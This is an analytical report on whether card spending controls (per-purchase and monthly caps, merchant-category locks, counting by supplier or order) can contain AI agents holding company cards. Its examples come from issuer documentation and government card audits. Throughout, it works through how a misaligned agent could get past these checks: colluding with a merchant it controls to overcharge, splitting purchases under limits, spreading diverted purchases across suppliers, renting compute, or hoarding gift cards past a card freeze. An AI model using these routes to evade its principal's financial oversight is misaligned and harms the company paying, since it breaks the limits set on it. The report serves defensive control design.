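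A company's cap limits only that company's losses. Thousands of firms may run agents on the same model, and if that model were misaligned, the total exposure would be the sum of all their budgets. Each firm would see only its own small loss, but a large card issuer or the model's developer might be able to notice the same odd purchases across many customers.

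## Can a card be charged more than its limit?

A card can be charged more than its limit because spending rules apply when the issuer approves a purchase, not when the merchant later collects the money. At Stripe, freezing an agent's card stops new purchases, but merchants can still collect on purchases already approved. A firm with 40 agents, each capped at $2,000 a month, could pay more than $80,000 a month, and how much more depends mostly on its merchants.

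### A $75 approval and a $92 charge

In an example from Stripe's guide for agents, a merchant gets approval for $75 on the card of the agent handling order 8821, then claims $92. Stripe takes the full $92 from the company's balance. A limit of $75 per purchase would not have prevented this, because Stripe would have checked only the approved amount against the limit.

The company can try to recover the $17. Its software retrieves the original authorisation, compares the authorised amount with the amount charged, and opens a dispute for the difference on the ground that no valid authorisation covered it. Stripe forwards the dispute to the card network only after the company submits it, and an unsubmitted dispute expires 110 days after the charge clears. A company that didn't check its card records for six months would be too late to dispute overcharges from roughly the first ten weeks.

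Stripe suggests that agents make this comparison and file the disputes themselves. That works for an honest agent, but a misaligned agent that had agreed to the overcharge would have no reason to report it. A separate program or a person should therefore compare the sums.

The company might not get the whole $17 back, because card networks let some merchants charge more than the issuer approved. The allowance is 15% for most online purchases, according to *Handle Overcaptures*, a guide from the payments company Airwallex for its card customers. A merchant with that allowance could charge $86.25 on a $75 approval, which would leave only $5.75 of the $17 clearly open to challenge.

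### Tips, fees and other extras

The merchant causes this kind of overshoot, often with the buyer's consent. A restaurant adds a tip after the card is approved, or a supplier ships part of an order and charges for all of it. Sometimes the merchant enters the wrong amount. Stripe warns that tips and fees posted later can take a card over its spending limit. The charge for a foreign-currency purchase can also change slightly, since the amount in the card's own currency isn't final until capture.

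*Hold Adjustment Rules*, from Lithic, another card-issuing platform, lists how much US merchants may charge above the approved amount on Visa consumer cards. Airwallex's list covers more kinds of merchant.

| Merchant | Lithic: Visa consumer cards, US | Airwallex |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants and fast food | 30% | 20% |
| Bars, taxis, hairdressers and spas | 20% | 20% |
| Fuel pumps | Up to $175 on a $1 test charge | Not listed |
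| Hotels and cruise lines | Not listed | 15% |
| Car hire | Not listed | 15% or $75, whichever is greater |
| Other online purchases by the cardholder | Not listed | 15% |

Lithic cautions that the figures vary by network, region and card product, and a company's agent may well hold a commercial card with different terms. In some countries the allowance may be zero. PayPal lets merchants claim up to 115% of the order by default, according to its error message *MAX_CAPTURE_AMOUNT_EXCEEDED*, but local rules, for instance in countries under the EU payments directive PSD2, prohibit claiming more than the payer authorised.

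For an agent that buys inventory online, the last row of the table is usually the one that applies. At 15% extra, the $99 keyboard could cost $113.85 on a card limited to $100 per purchase.

Issuers' documentation has little information on how often this happens. According to Lithic's *Transaction Flow*, the amount claimed matches the amount approved in most transactions, and payments that follow none of its standard patterns are rare, but it gives no rate for either.

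### Claims that nobody approved

A merchant can also claim a payment without authorisation, which the industry calls a force capture or force post. *Spending card (negative balance)*, a help page from Procurify, a spend-management platform that uses Stripe's cards, explains that a merchant may do this even after the issuer has declined the purchase. Some of these claims are legitimate, so Procurify's customers can't block them and have to dispute the bad ones. The usual legitimate example is a snack bought on a plane, where the terminal is offline and sends the sale after landing.

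Other issuers have the same obligation. Marqeta must process every claim it receives, and Galileo's *Force-Post Simulation* describes a duty to post a $30 claim with no matching authorisation. Lithic's *Spend Limits* states that its limits cannot block such charges.

Marqeta lists another cause besides offline terminals on planes, on toll roads and in car parks. Sometimes it cannot match a merchant's claim to the approval because the details differ. It then posts the claim as new and leaves the original hold in place, so a $99 keyboard ties up $198 until the hold lapses, typically nine days after the approval. A merchant can also claim after the hold has lapsed. If the company has already spent the released money, the late claim can push its balance below zero. Lithic cannot reject late claims either, but it regards them as a possible sign of bad merchant behaviour and says they may be open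 to chargeback.

Card networks have begun to charge fees for claims sent without an approved authorisation. Since April 2026, Mastercard has charged US acquirers $0.09 for each one, according to Complete Merchant Solutions' *Fee Adjustments*, a notice of changes to card fees. The fee suggests that such claims are common enough to be worth charging for, though not how common. Nine cents won't deter anyone who means to overcharge. Since October, according to Fiserv's *Fall 2026 Card Brand Updates*, an issuer that disputes an online charge over its authorisation can also add a $25 fee, which the merchant gets back only by proving that a valid authorisation existed. In Stripe's example, the merchant would risk that fee to keep $17. A further $50 may follow if the case goes to arbitration.

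### Hotels, hire cars and subscriptions

Hotels and car-hire firms often can't know the final price when a customer checks in, so they ask for more as the bill grows. The industry calls this an incremental authorisation, and the requests reach the company. In an example from Stripe, a hotel with approval for $100 asks for $20 more, and the company's software can approve the new total of $120 or decline the extra and leave the first $100 in force. Stripe reports the $20 and the original $100 as separate figures, so a careful rule adds them up. A rule that looks only at the new request would pass a long series of small increases, and Marqeta sets no limit on how many there can be.

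The final bill can still exceed the total the company approved. Fiserv reports that since October 2026 Visa has charged car hire firms a fee of 0.25% on the part of a claim that is more than 15% above the approved total. If a hire is approved at $400 and billed at $600, the fee applies to the $140 above $460 and comes to 35 cents.

In a subscription, the merchant starts each charge on a stored card, relying on the consent the agent gave when it signed up. Each charge goes through authorisation, so the limits on amount still apply, but the expiry date may not. Stripe declines ordinary purchases on an expired card but permits recurring ones until the company cancels the card or deactivates the cardholder. Replacing the card may not end the subscription either, because merchants can look up a customer's new details through a card-updating service. *Upcoming Billing Change*, a notice from the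 payment processor TabaPay, describes a $0.09 fee that has applied in the United States since April 2026 when a merchant bills a recurring payment to outdated details and newer ones are available. An agent can therefore commit its principal to payments that continue after the card's expiry date and after the agent's task has ended.

### Delays and missed deadlines

A monthly limit also depends on the issuer knowing how much the agent has already spent. Stripe adds up spending on a "best-effort basis", with a delay of up to 30 seconds. If an agent has used $950 of a $1,000 limit and makes two $40 purchases a few seconds apart, Stripe should decline the second, which would bring the total to $1,030. But it may approve both if its total is still $950. Lithic's totals have the same weakness, and the company warns that spending can exceed a limit in edge cases.

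An agent could cause this overshoot without any merchant's help, so it is more relevant to a misaligned agent than a restaurant tip is. A limit per authorisation doesn't depend on a running total, so the delay doesn't weaken it. The company can also keep its own running total. HCB, a platform that gives organisations cards issued by Stripe, uses its own software to check how much money each card has available before it approves a purchase.

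The two issuers also define a month differently. Stripe's monthly limit restarts on the first, while Lithic's covers about the 25 days before each purchase. With Lithic, an agent that spent its whole $2,000 on 20 November would still have nothing left on 2 December. But because the window is shorter than a calendar month, an agent could use up to 15 full budgets in a year instead of 12.

The two-second deadline for a live approval request has less effect on the size of a loss, because a missed reply can't by itself approve a charge above the fixed rules. Unanswered requests are declined at HCB. Lithic also treats a late or garbled reply as a refusal, even if the customer meant to approve.

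Sometimes the issuer fails to answer, and the card network decides in its place, which is called stand-in processing. Networks can't see cardholders' balances, so Marqeta expects its customers to choose automatic refusal, though they may set an amount that the network can approve. For most Lithic customers, the network refuses the payment. Certain large customers can choose approval instead, but Lithic warns them that the network may then approve a payment they declined if their answer arrived too late. For agents' cards, refusal is the better setting unless a missed purchase would do more harm than an unauthorised one.

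### How far over can the total go?

The most a merchant can claim above the approved amount is a percentage of that amount, so a limit per authorisation also limits the overshoot on each purchase. In the worst case, where every merchant claims the maximum of 15% extra on every purchase, a $100 purchase would cost $115, an agent with a $2,000 monthly cap could spend $2,300, and the 40 agents together could spend $92,000 instead of $80,000.

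A prefunded balance limits the total approved across all the cards. A company that puts in $50,000 and doesn't top it up can't have more than $50,000 approved, even if the monthly totals lag. If the final charges were 15% higher than the approved amounts, the company could pay $57,500.

However, HCB explains that organisations on its platform can end up with negative balances because it can't reject claims above the approved sum or claims with no approval. Neither the limit per authorisation nor the balance restricts the size of a force capture, so the company must rely on noticing the charge and disputing it.

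Lithic added a partial remedy in May 2026, described in its *New Hold Adjustment Rule Type Available in the Auth Rules API* (2026). A company can reserve more than the approved amount, for instance $65 for a $50 restaurant bill, and Lithic declines the purchase if the balance won't cover $65. This keeps money available for a later tip but doesn't cap the bill, and Lithic still counts only $50 against the spending limit when it approves the purchase.

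### Who could exploit the gap?

An agent can't send a capture, because only merchants and their acquirers can. If a merchant overcharges an honest agent, the company has an ordinary billing dispute, with a clear record that the approved and captured sums don't match. Overcharging is more serious when the merchant and agent act together, and the clearest case is a merchant that the agent controls. The merchant could claim more than the approved sum, and the agent, if it also did the bookkeeping, could record the difference as a delivery charge.

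Even then, overcharging is a poor way to divert money while the agent has budget left. The agent and merchant could instead put through an ordinary purchase at the approved price, and the records would match. Overcharging leaves a mismatch that simple software can find, gives the company grounds for a dispute and exposes the merchant to penalties. They would have reason to do it mainly once the budget had run out, or if they wanted one large sum and expected to be gone before anyone disputed it. A daily comparison of approved and settled amounts, run by something other than the agent, would catch most attempts well within the 110 days.

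Mastercard's *Simple connections, smarter controls* (2025) introduced "clearing controls", which let issuers apply amount limits and category restrictions again when a merchant's claim arrives and block the claim before settlement. Mastercard (2026) announced in July that the bank Citi was already using them and expected later that year to become the first issuer to offer them worldwide. An agent's card gets this second check only if it is a Mastercard virtual card and its issuer has adopted the controls.

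## Do merchant-category locks keep spending in the permitted category?

A category lock stops an agent from paying merchants outside the permitted codes, but it doesn't control what the agent buys from permitted merchants, because the code describes a merchant's main business. A lock therefore restricts purchases fairly tightly on a card meant for airlines, which sell little besides travel, and only loosely on a card that can pay a general retailer.

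### Who assigns the code

The merchant's acquirer assigns its merchant category code under rules set by the card networks. Visa (2025), in its merchant data manual, instructs acquirers to choose the code that best describes the merchant's primary business, measured by annual sales. A merchant with several lines of business can use its biggest line's code for all its sales or have a separate code for each line. In one of Visa's examples, a shop sells books, stationery, newspapers and music CDs. Books make up most of its sales, so its code is 5942, for bookshops, and a card locked to that code could also buy the CDs.

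According to Ramp's help page *Setting up category and merchant restrictions*, merchants set the code in their payment terminal's settings. The two accounts may describe different steps in the same process, since an acquirer has to rely partly on what a merchant tells it. Either way, the company that owns the agent's card doesn't choose the code.

Visa requires particular codes for a few kinds of transaction, whatever the merchant's main business. Sales of quasi-cash, such as money orders, traveller's cheques or cryptocurrency, must carry a quasi-cash code. A website that takes bets must generally use a gambling code for everything it sells. So blocks on quasi-cash and gambling should be more reliable than a block on, say, electronics, as long as merchants and acquirers follow the rules.

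### Payment facilitators

Many small merchants accept cards through a payment facilitator, which signs them up and collects payments for them, instead of dealing directly with an acquirer. Under Visa's rules, the facilitator must assess each merchant's business and choose its category code. Visa holds the acquirer responsible for overseeing its facilitators. A category lock on an agent's card thus depends on checks by a company that may have no relationship with the agent's principal, and the issuer can't tell how carefully the facilitator chose the code.

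The company can also check the merchant's name, which a facilitator may show alone or after its own name and an asterisk. Software that answers approval requests could refer any unfamiliar name to a person, which would be especially useful for newly created merchants.

### Marketplaces and general retailers

An online marketplace brings many sellers together and handles their payments. Visa allows a marketplace that sells several lines of goods to use a single merchant category code, 5262. In one of Visa's examples, a fictitious marketplace for sheep farmers, customers can pay several sellers in one transaction. The marketplace may put only its own name on the charge, so the issuer may not learn which sellers the agent paid.

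If a company permits purchases from marketplaces and general retailers, the agent can buy anything they sell, including gift cards. The company can leave these merchants off the permitted list, but it then gives up some sensible purchases, such as a keyboard that may be cheapest on a marketplace.

### Wrong codes

A merchant's category code can also be wrong or out of date. Visa gives the example of a beauty salon whose spa began to bring in more money than the salon itself. The salon's code no longer described the main business, so the owner had to switch to the spa code or give the spa its own card terminal and code. Visa strongly recommends that acquirers review codes periodically.

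A merchant in a category that issuers often block has a reason to want the wrong code. Visa can require an acquirer to correct a code. It also forbids merchants to keep changing their names to hide from compliance programmes, according to Visa's *Standards Reminders for Merchant Name Descriptor Field*. These rules let Visa act once someone notices the problem, but the issuer would still approve the charge at the time of purchase.

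Nobody seems to have published a measure of how often merchants have the wrong code. According to GSA, the agency that runs the US government's card programme, auditors who reviewed the Interior Department's charge cards recommended that the department verify the accuracy of merchant codes. Visa (2026) warns customers of its payment-control service that the controls won't work correctly if the transaction data is missing, inconsistent or inaccurate, and it accepts no liability if a control fails to block a payment.

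### What audits of government cards found

The US National Archives locks its employees' purchase cards to a standard list of merchant category codes, and the bank rejects purchases outside that list. An employee who needs another kind of merchant, such as a food shop, emails the finance office, which can add the code to that employee's card.

*Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (NARA OIG, 2025) examined 24 purchases made under non-standard merchant category codes. In 19 of them, the finance office hadn't obtained enough information to judge whether the employee needed the code. The auditors had picked high-risk transactions, so the rate for the whole programme may well be lower, and a poorly justified code doesn't prove that a purchase was improper. But an added code stayed on the card until someone removed it, and NARA had no process for removing codes. If an agent's card worked the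 same way, one legitimate order from a food shop could leave the card usable at every food shop indefinitely.

The US Defense Department has a stricter procedure for its purchase cards. *Merchant Authorization Controls (MAC)*, part of the department's rules, requires a cardholder who wants an exception to name the merchant, item, exact amount and expected date. The cardholder must also justify the purchase and describe any efforts to find another source. If a senior official agrees, an administrator opens the category, the merchant resubmits the charge, and the administrator closes the category. A company could adopt the same procedure for agents and have software close the category automatically.

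The US Department of Defense's travel card policy named no forbidden categories when its inspector general audited the cards for *DoD Cardholders Used Their Government Travel Cards for Personal Use at Casinos* (2015). Cardholders made about 20 million charges in the year to June 2014. The auditors identified 4,437 charges, worth $952,258, that were probably personal spending at casinos, and another 900, worth $96,576, at adult entertainment venues. Together these came to about 3 cents in every $100 spent on the cards. However, the auditors looked for only these two kinds of misuse, and cardholders were personally liable for their bills, which gave them a reason for restraint that an AI agent doesn't have.

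The same figures suggest that a block on casinos would have stopped mostly legitimate charges. Cardholders made 24,119 charges at US casinos that year, and the auditors judged only 18% of them likely to be personal. Many casinos are also hotels, where a traveller may have good reason to stay. A complete block would have declined about 19,700 charges, worth $2.3 million, that the auditors didn't count as misuse.

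After that audit, the department added the names of casinos and adult venues to software that flags suspicious charges for review. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD Government Travel Charge Card Program* (2025) found that nobody updated the list when Global Cash Access, which runs cash machines for the gambling industry, changed its name to Everi. The company had accounted for more than 30% of the casino machines identified in the first audit. Over the next audit's 15-month sample, the software failed to flag 1,666 Everi transactions worth $237,950.

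One Air Force cardholder made 23 transactions worth $10,633 at two Maryland casinos. The list of blocked merchants had missed this spending, but the bank declined nine more transactions, worth $3,567, because they exceeded the card's credit limit. A block on gambling codes might not have helped, because Visa's rules give cash-machine withdrawals a cash code, 6011. An agent can't put a virtual card into a cash machine, but its card's list of merchant names can go out of date in the same way.

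The auditors found a similar problem with Google, a general seller. Reviewers had judged 149 Google charges to be misuse, abuse or potential fraud, more than for any other merchant without a travel purpose. They had not reviewed another 6,139 charges from January 2020 to April 2024, worth $149,692 in total, or about $24 each. Many were purchases through the Google Play app store, including games, music and television subscriptions, cloud storage and adult-rated live video. The auditors considered all of these charges inappropriate on a travel card.

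### Ramp's 13 blocked categories

According to Ramp's *Limits & restrictions*, the 13 codes closed to its agent cards cover quasi-cash, securities brokers, betting, certain sales by financial institutions, dating services, drugs and pharmacies (two codes), tobacco shops, digital games, computer network and information services, and direct marketing (three codes). Visa labels the same 13 codes "high integrity risk" when the buyer isn't present in person, which probably explains Ramp's choice. Visa's list covers trades in which illegal sales and disputes are a particular concern, which is a different problem from a disloyal buyer.

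The Defense Department's purchase cards have a hard block on 27 codes, and only five of them are on Ramp's list.

| Type of merchant | Ramp's agent cards | Defense Department purchase cards |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-cash, securities brokers, general betting | Blocked | Blocked |
| Money transfers | Not listed | Blocked |
| Government lotteries, licensed online casinos and racing | Not listed | Blocked |
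| Taxes, fines and bail | Not listed | Blocked |
| Political and religious organisations | Not listed | Blocked |
| Pharmacies, tobacco shops, telemarketing, digital games | Blocked | Not on the hard-block list |

A company can close many of these gaps itself. Ramp's customers can permit or block 43 broader categories on the fund an agent draws on, including gambling, political organisations, government services and cloud computing. Blocking cloud computing is sensible for any agent that doesn't need it, since a misaligned agent might try to rent chips. Permitting only the few categories an agent needs is tighter than blocking bad ones, because the company doesn't have to anticipate every bad category.

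Neither Ramp's list nor the department's hard block covers marketplaces or general retailers. Ramp blocks tobacco shops, for example, but a supermarket that sells cigarettes would normally have a supermarket code. So the 13 blocks rule out the most direct ways to turn a card into cash-like assets or bets, but do little to stop purchases of goods that many kinds of shop sell.

Ramp's list also rules out some legitimate purchases. It blocks every merchant under the codes for computer network and information services and for digital games. Visa treats the first code as high-risk only when the merchant sells access to file-sharing services, and the second only when players bet on games of skill. An agent buying stock for a clinic would also run into Ramp's blocks on pharmacies and drug suppliers.

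### Tighter locks

A company can limit a card to named merchants. On Ramp, for instance, an administrator can permit only Amazon on a card or fund, or block a merchant on every card in the company. A list of permitted merchants also restricts the agent's choice on Ramp's agent cards, which work at only one merchant but otherwise let the agent choose it. The lock works well with a specialist supplier, but with Amazon it has the same weakness as a marketplace code, because the agent can still buy anything on the site.

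The issuer needs a reliable way to recognise the merchant, and matching on names is awkward. In the travel-card audit, Google's charges appeared under 883 different merchant names, such as "Google Roblox" and "Google Storage", so a rule that looked for one exact name would have missed most of them. Visa requires a merchant to spell its name consistently, which helps, but one company may trade under several names.

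A merchant ID, the identifier an acquirer gives a merchant's account, is more precise, though Stripe's rules on merchant IDs were still in preview in May 2026. Locking a card to one ID can also cause mistaken refusals, because Visa allows a merchant to have a separate identifier for each line of business. A card locked to a supplier's computer department might not work in its furniture department.

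Visa's Commercial Supplier Validation uses a database to match the supplier a company means to pay with merchant records in Visa's network. The issuer can then restrict the card to validated suppliers. This is probably the best of these locks for an agent that buys from the same 20 wholesalers every month, though it identifies only who receives the money, not what the agent bought.

Item-level purchase data can show what the agent bought. Some merchants send Level 3 data, which gives a description, quantity and price for each item, with their claim for payment. It usually arrives after the issuer has approved the purchase, so it helps a reviewer find a diverted purchase but doesn't block it. Many merchants don't send it, and the company then depends on receipts and on people confirming that goods arrived. Even organisations with formal rules do this inconsistently. NARA OIG reported 11 instances,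 in a sample of 49 transactions, in which the Archives couldn't adequately document that it had received and accepted the goods.

### The cost in declined purchases

All these locks sometimes decline purchases that the company wants. In Ramp's example, a card limited to restaurants might not work at a neighbourhood restaurant because Ramp classifies it as a grocery shop. Ramp sends a text message about the refusal, and an administrator can change the restriction. Ramp doesn't report how often its locks decline wanted purchases. If they declined 2% of the 800 monthly charges at the firm with 40 agents, staff would have to handle 16 exceptions a month. That is manageable, but leaving a category open is less work than reopening it each time, which is why extra codes stayed open at the National Archives.

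Cards tied to one merchant and one purchase can fail on legitimate payments. Ramp says some bill-payment processors, most often Paymentus, have trouble accepting its single-use cards. Its agent cards also don't support 3-D Secure, an extra identity check on online payments that is common in Britain, the European Economic Area, India, Japan and Australia. An agent may therefore be unable to pay an acceptable supplier in those places.

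How much a merchant lock hinders an agent depends mainly on the agent's job. A lock would rarely block an agent that reorders keyboards from Acme. If the agent's job is to find cheaper suppliers, the lock would block purchases from each new supplier it found until someone at the company approved that supplier.

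## Do limits stop many small charges?

A monthly cap stops small charges once they add up to the cap. A limit per purchase doesn't, because the issuer checks each charge separately. If each agent has its own monthly cap, the issuer doesn't count what other agents pay the same supplier. Auditors and card networks have long dealt with people who keep each payment small, such as employees who split a purchase and fraudsters who test stolen card numbers.

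### Split purchases

A buyer makes a split purchase by dividing one need into several payments so that each stays below a limit. In US government buying, that limit is usually the micro-purchase threshold, the value up to which federal employees can buy without seeking competing offers. Congress set it at $2,500 in 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*, and it has risen since. Federal rules forbid cardholders to divide a larger purchase to get under the threshold, according to *Alleged Split Purchases at the VA St. Louis Health Care System* (2018), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

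A recent case at the US National Archives shows how splitting a purchase can get around a card limit. An employee with a limit of $5,000 per purchase had to pay $5,794.71 for a truck shipment to a presidential library. According to the agency's inspector general (NARA OIG), the employee paid the same merchant $3,209.77 and $2,584.94 one minute apart. Each payment was below the limit, so the bank had no reason to refuse either under the card's settings. Both charges were on one invoice and one purchase request, where a reviewer could have spotted the split. The inspector general had recommended in 2019 that the agency tell its approving officials to look for split purchases, but the agency hadn't done so by August 2025.

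Many people split purchases to avoid paperwork rather than to steal. *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, describes an Agriculture Department employee who bought a Toyota Land Cruiser with two $25,000 cheques and one for $7,811, because $25,000 was the most he could write on one cheque. The car went to the overseas office that had asked for it. *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards* (2017), by the Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General, describes staff who made 18 split purchases of restroom supplies, worth about $73,000, after a supply contract expired.

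An AI agent could also split a purchase just to finish its task. An agent with a $100 limit and a $180 order to fill might pay in two parts. Its principal would get the goods, but the limit would no longer stop larger purchases from going through without review.

### How often auditors find them

GAO's 2008 audit covered federal purchase cards in the year to June 2006. GAO drew 96 purchases at random from more than 16 million above $50, and another 96 from more than 600,000 above the $2,500 threshold. For each purchase, it asked the agency to show that someone had authorised it and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. GAO estimated that agencies could not show one or both for 41% of purchases above $50 and 48% of those above $2,500, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

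These rates measure missing evidence, not fraud or splitting. GSA, which manages the card programme, objected that GAO had counted some appropriate purchases as failures. GAO looked for splits by searching bank records for several purchases by the same cardholder from the same seller on the same day, but it didn't estimate how common splits were. A later GAO audit, *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), found little evidence of potential fraud in small purchases, though the paperwork still had gaps. That is mildly reassuring about people, who can lose their jobs over a dishonest purchase, but it is weaker evidence about AI agents.

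Audits of particular sites measured how often purchases were split, and the rates vary widely. The Veterans Affairs inspector general reviewed purchases in the department's New Jersey health system after a criminal investigation there. The Washington Examiner's *South Carolina Veterans Affairs employees misused government purchasing cards, IG finds* reported a similar audit, in which one employee ordered $2,800 of keys and $2,683 of locks from the same seller seven minutes apart. The St Louis audit examined purchases from 2014 and 2015.

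| Site | Purchases examined | Split purchases found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA, New Jersey | 76 | 64 | 84% |
| VA, South Carolina | 139 | 35 | 25% |
| VA, St Louis | 268 | 25 | 9% |
| National Archives | 49 | 1 | 2% |

The table can't show a typical rate, because auditors went to New Jersey after suspecting a problem there and picked high-risk purchases at the Archives. From the New Jersey sample, VA OIG estimated that staff had made about 4,750 split purchases worth $8.9 million in 18 months, or roughly $1,900 each. More recently, the Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) found several instances of city employees splitting transactions to get round their limits.

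VA OIG has also searched the whole department's card records for possible splits, but it did not check whether the payments it flagged really were splits. Its *Fiscal Year 2019 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2020) reports that flagged payments fell from 9.9% of all transactions in 2018 to 3.2% in 2019. The *Fiscal Year 2020 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2021) reports a share of 1.8% in 2020, but the department had doubled its threshold to $20,000 in March 2020, which may explain part of that fall. The *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024) covers the year to June 2023, when the threshold was $10,000 again, and reports that flagged payments made up 0.73% of transactions and 3.43% of the money spent. These payments formed 12,144 potential splits worth more than $188 million, with an average of about four payments of $4,000 in each.

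In 2019, the inspectors searched for same-day payments on one card to one merchant that together exceeded the threshold. In 2023, they dropped the merchant condition, so the search could also flag an employee who paid four unrelated suppliers in one day. The broader search still flagged far fewer payments, which suggests that the decline since 2019 is real.

Both rules add up payments on one card. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes a Commerce Department manager who told five employees to split the payments on monthly telecommunications invoices. If each employee used a separate card, neither VA search would have connected the payments. Only someone who added them up by supplier or invoice would have seen the full amount.

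### Small payments that nobody added up

Other cases in GAO's 2008 audit involved many payments that nobody added up. A subcontractor that fitted tyres charged an Agriculture Department card 91 times between July 2005 and March 2006, for a total of $115,000. The charges averaged about $1,260, half the threshold at the time. Neither the cardholder nor the approving official noticed for nine months. The bank accepted disputes only within 60 days of a charge, so the cardholder could recover just $39,000.

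Over six years, a Forest Service employee wrote roughly 180 cheques to a boyfriend who shared a bank account with the employee. The cheques averaged under $3,600 but came to more than $642,000. The agency learned of them from a whistleblower. A report listing the total paid to each recipient would have shown a private individual receiving over $100,000 a year from a firefighting budget.

A reviewer can sometimes catch a series of small charges by reading the card statement, without adding them up. A postmaster charged more than $1,100 to a government card for online dating services over 15 months. These were the only charges on the card in that period, and the Postal Service paid all of them.

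### Prices just below the limit

A buyer can also stay under a threshold by adjusting the value of a single contract. The economists Ján Palguta and Filip Pertold studied this in the Czech Republic, where a reform let officials choose which firms could compete for contracts below certain values. After the reform, contracts bunched just below the new thresholds, and companies with anonymous owners were more likely to win them. The comparison with contract values before the reform makes the finding persuasive, because prices may cluster at some values for innocent reasons.

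A company could look for the same pattern in its agents' spending, but it would need a similar baseline. At the firm with 40 agents, a cluster of $99 charges under a $100 limit might appear only because the agents buy keyboards that cost $99. A cluster that first appears after the firm sets the limit, or that moves when the firm changes it, would be better evidence that agents are adjusting their purchases to stay under the limit.

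### Card testing

Fraudsters try small payments on stolen or guessed card details to see which ones work. Visa estimated in 2024 that these attacks, which it calls enumeration, led to $1.1 billion in fraud losses a year. A spending limit does little to stop the tests because the amounts are tiny. Most of the loss comes later, when someone uses or sells the working number.

Card networks therefore monitor the number of attempts as well as their value. Under the monitoring programme that Visa introduced in 2025, a merchant could face penalties if it had at least 300,000 suspected test payments in a month and they made up at least 20% of its authorisation requests. A merchant with a few hundred of these payments is far below the threshold, even if the same fraudster is active at many others.

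Researchers at Newcastle University showed in 2016 why it matters where payment attempts are counted. They found that Visa's network didn't detect repeated guesses at a card's details when the attempts were spread over many websites, each of which received only a few failed attempts. Mastercard's network counted attempts centrally and detected such spread-out guessing after fewer than ten. Visa replied that the research had ignored other layers of fraud prevention. The finding is also old, and in 2024 Visa launched a score that uses data from across its network to rate online payments for signs of card testing.

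Stripe offers card-testing detection to companies that issue cards to agents, but like its other fraud signals, this helps against thieves and not against an agent misusing its own card. The Newcastle result shows that someone who sees all the attempts can catch a pattern that would not look suspicious on any single website. A company with many agents can miss a similar pattern if each card has its own limit and nobody looks at the cards together.

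### Counting by agent, supplier and purpose

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) make the same point about agents in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain systems that let agents pay one another. They argue that a series of valid payments can exceed what the principal intended through repetition, fragmentation or timing. Colluding agents could also split the spending while each obeyed its own rules. The argument is based on how the systems work, not on an experiment. It is also too broad for cards, since a monthly limit on a Stripe cardholder does count past spending. But that limit doesn't add up what different cardholders pay the same supplier or spend on the same order.

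Suppose again that each of the firm's 40 agents diverts one of its 20 monthly $100 purchases. If the 760 honest purchases are spread evenly over 20 regular suppliers, each supplier receives 38 a month. Whether the firm can spot the diversion depends on how it adds up the charges and where the diverted money goes.

| Charges added up by | All 40 diverted purchases go to one new supplier | Diverted purchases are spread over the 20 regular suppliers |
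|---|---|---|
| Agent | One odd purchase among each agent's 20 | One odd purchase among each agent's 20 |
| Supplier | The new supplier gets 40 purchases, more than any regular one | Each supplier gets 40 purchases instead of 38 |
| Order | 40 purchases with no genuine order behind them | 40 purchases with no genuine order behind them |

Adding up charges by agent doesn't help in either case. Adding them up by supplier exposes a new supplier in the first month, but it wouldn't expose two extra purchases a month at a regular one. If orders arrive at random, a supplier's monthly count would normally vary by about six. After six months, each supplier would have 12 extra purchases on top of 228, still within the ordinary variation of about 15.

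Adding up charges by order works in both cases if the firm can link each charge to an order. The notes on Stripe's sample cards include the order number, and another example adds a cost centre, the department that bears the expense. The notes stay attached to the card's transactions after settlement, so software can add up spending by any of them. If order 8821 calls for one $99 keyboard and two $99 charges carry its number, the total is $198, twice what the order calls for, although each charge is below the $100 limit. The same check would catch an agent that paid for a $180 order in two parts.

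The order number is useful only if it comes from somewhere other than the agent. The company's ordering software can write it into the notes of each single-purchase card it creates, and a separate program can compare the total with the customer's order. An agent with a standing card, such as Mercury's, uses the same card number for many orders, so the company would have to match charges to orders afterwards, without relying solely on the agent's account of each charge.

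With Ramp's one-purchase cards, a count of purchases per card never exceeds one, so the company needs to add up spending by agent or by fund. A count by agent is reliable only if nobody else uses the card. NARA OIG found two cases, totaling $3,569, in which an employee other than the cardholder apparently made the purchase. In one, the employee had saved the card's details in a personal account on a shopping website.

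Counting charges by supplier requires knowing who each supplier is. The Department of Veterans Affairs discourages payments through services such as PayPal and Venmo, partly because they don't always disclose the merchant's name. Its Office of Inspector General still found about 2,000 potentially unauthorised payments through such services in a year, worth $2.6 million. A company that records these payments under the service's name could count 20 suppliers as one.

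Stripe suggests that companies scan a cardholder's recent transactions for unfamiliar businesses, unusually large amounts and charges at odd hours. Its example retrieves up to 100 transactions for one cardholder, which covers five months for an agent that makes 20 purchases a month. A $100 purchase from a regular supplier would pass all three checks. Scanning the whole firm's transactions together would be better, because the firm would notice if 40 agents started paying the same new business.

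A company can also total the charges before it approves a purchase. Stripe can send live approval requests for every card to the same company software, which could keep running totals by supplier and by order. The software could decline a charge that takes order 8821 above its expected cost, or ask a person to look at a new supplier once three agents have tried to pay it. Checking the total before the purchase prevents a loss that an auditor would only find later.

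More counting also produces more false alarms. GAO's search for the same buyer, seller and day would flag an agent that bought three keyboards from Acme for three different customers. If the firm's agents chose among the 20 suppliers and 30 days at random, the search would find about 13 such pairs of honest purchases a month. The search would find about 250 if each agent bought from only one supplier. Adding up charges by order avoids most of these alarms, because purchases for different customers have different order numbers.

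If the firm compared charges with genuine orders once a month, it would lose about $4,000 to this scheme before noticing. A daily comparison could reveal the first diverted purchases after a loss of a few hundred dollars. But an agent could also buy exactly what a genuine order called for and have it sent elsewhere. The totals would then match, and the firm would learn of the loss only by checking whether the keyboard had arrived.

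## Can restricted spending be converted into gift cards, goods and cash?

People have misused company and government cards to turn restricted spending into gift cards, goods and cash. An AI agent could buy many of the same things but would find it harder to turn them into money, because someone has to receive the goods and lawful buyers of gift cards usually want to know who is selling.

### Why conversion matters

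An agent can spend the money on its card only at merchants the card can pay, and only until the company freezes the card, which it can do at any time. A gift card bought with that money still works after the freeze, and the agent could pass it on. The agent could also save gift cards from several months and hold more than one month's cap, although this wouldn't raise the company's total loss.

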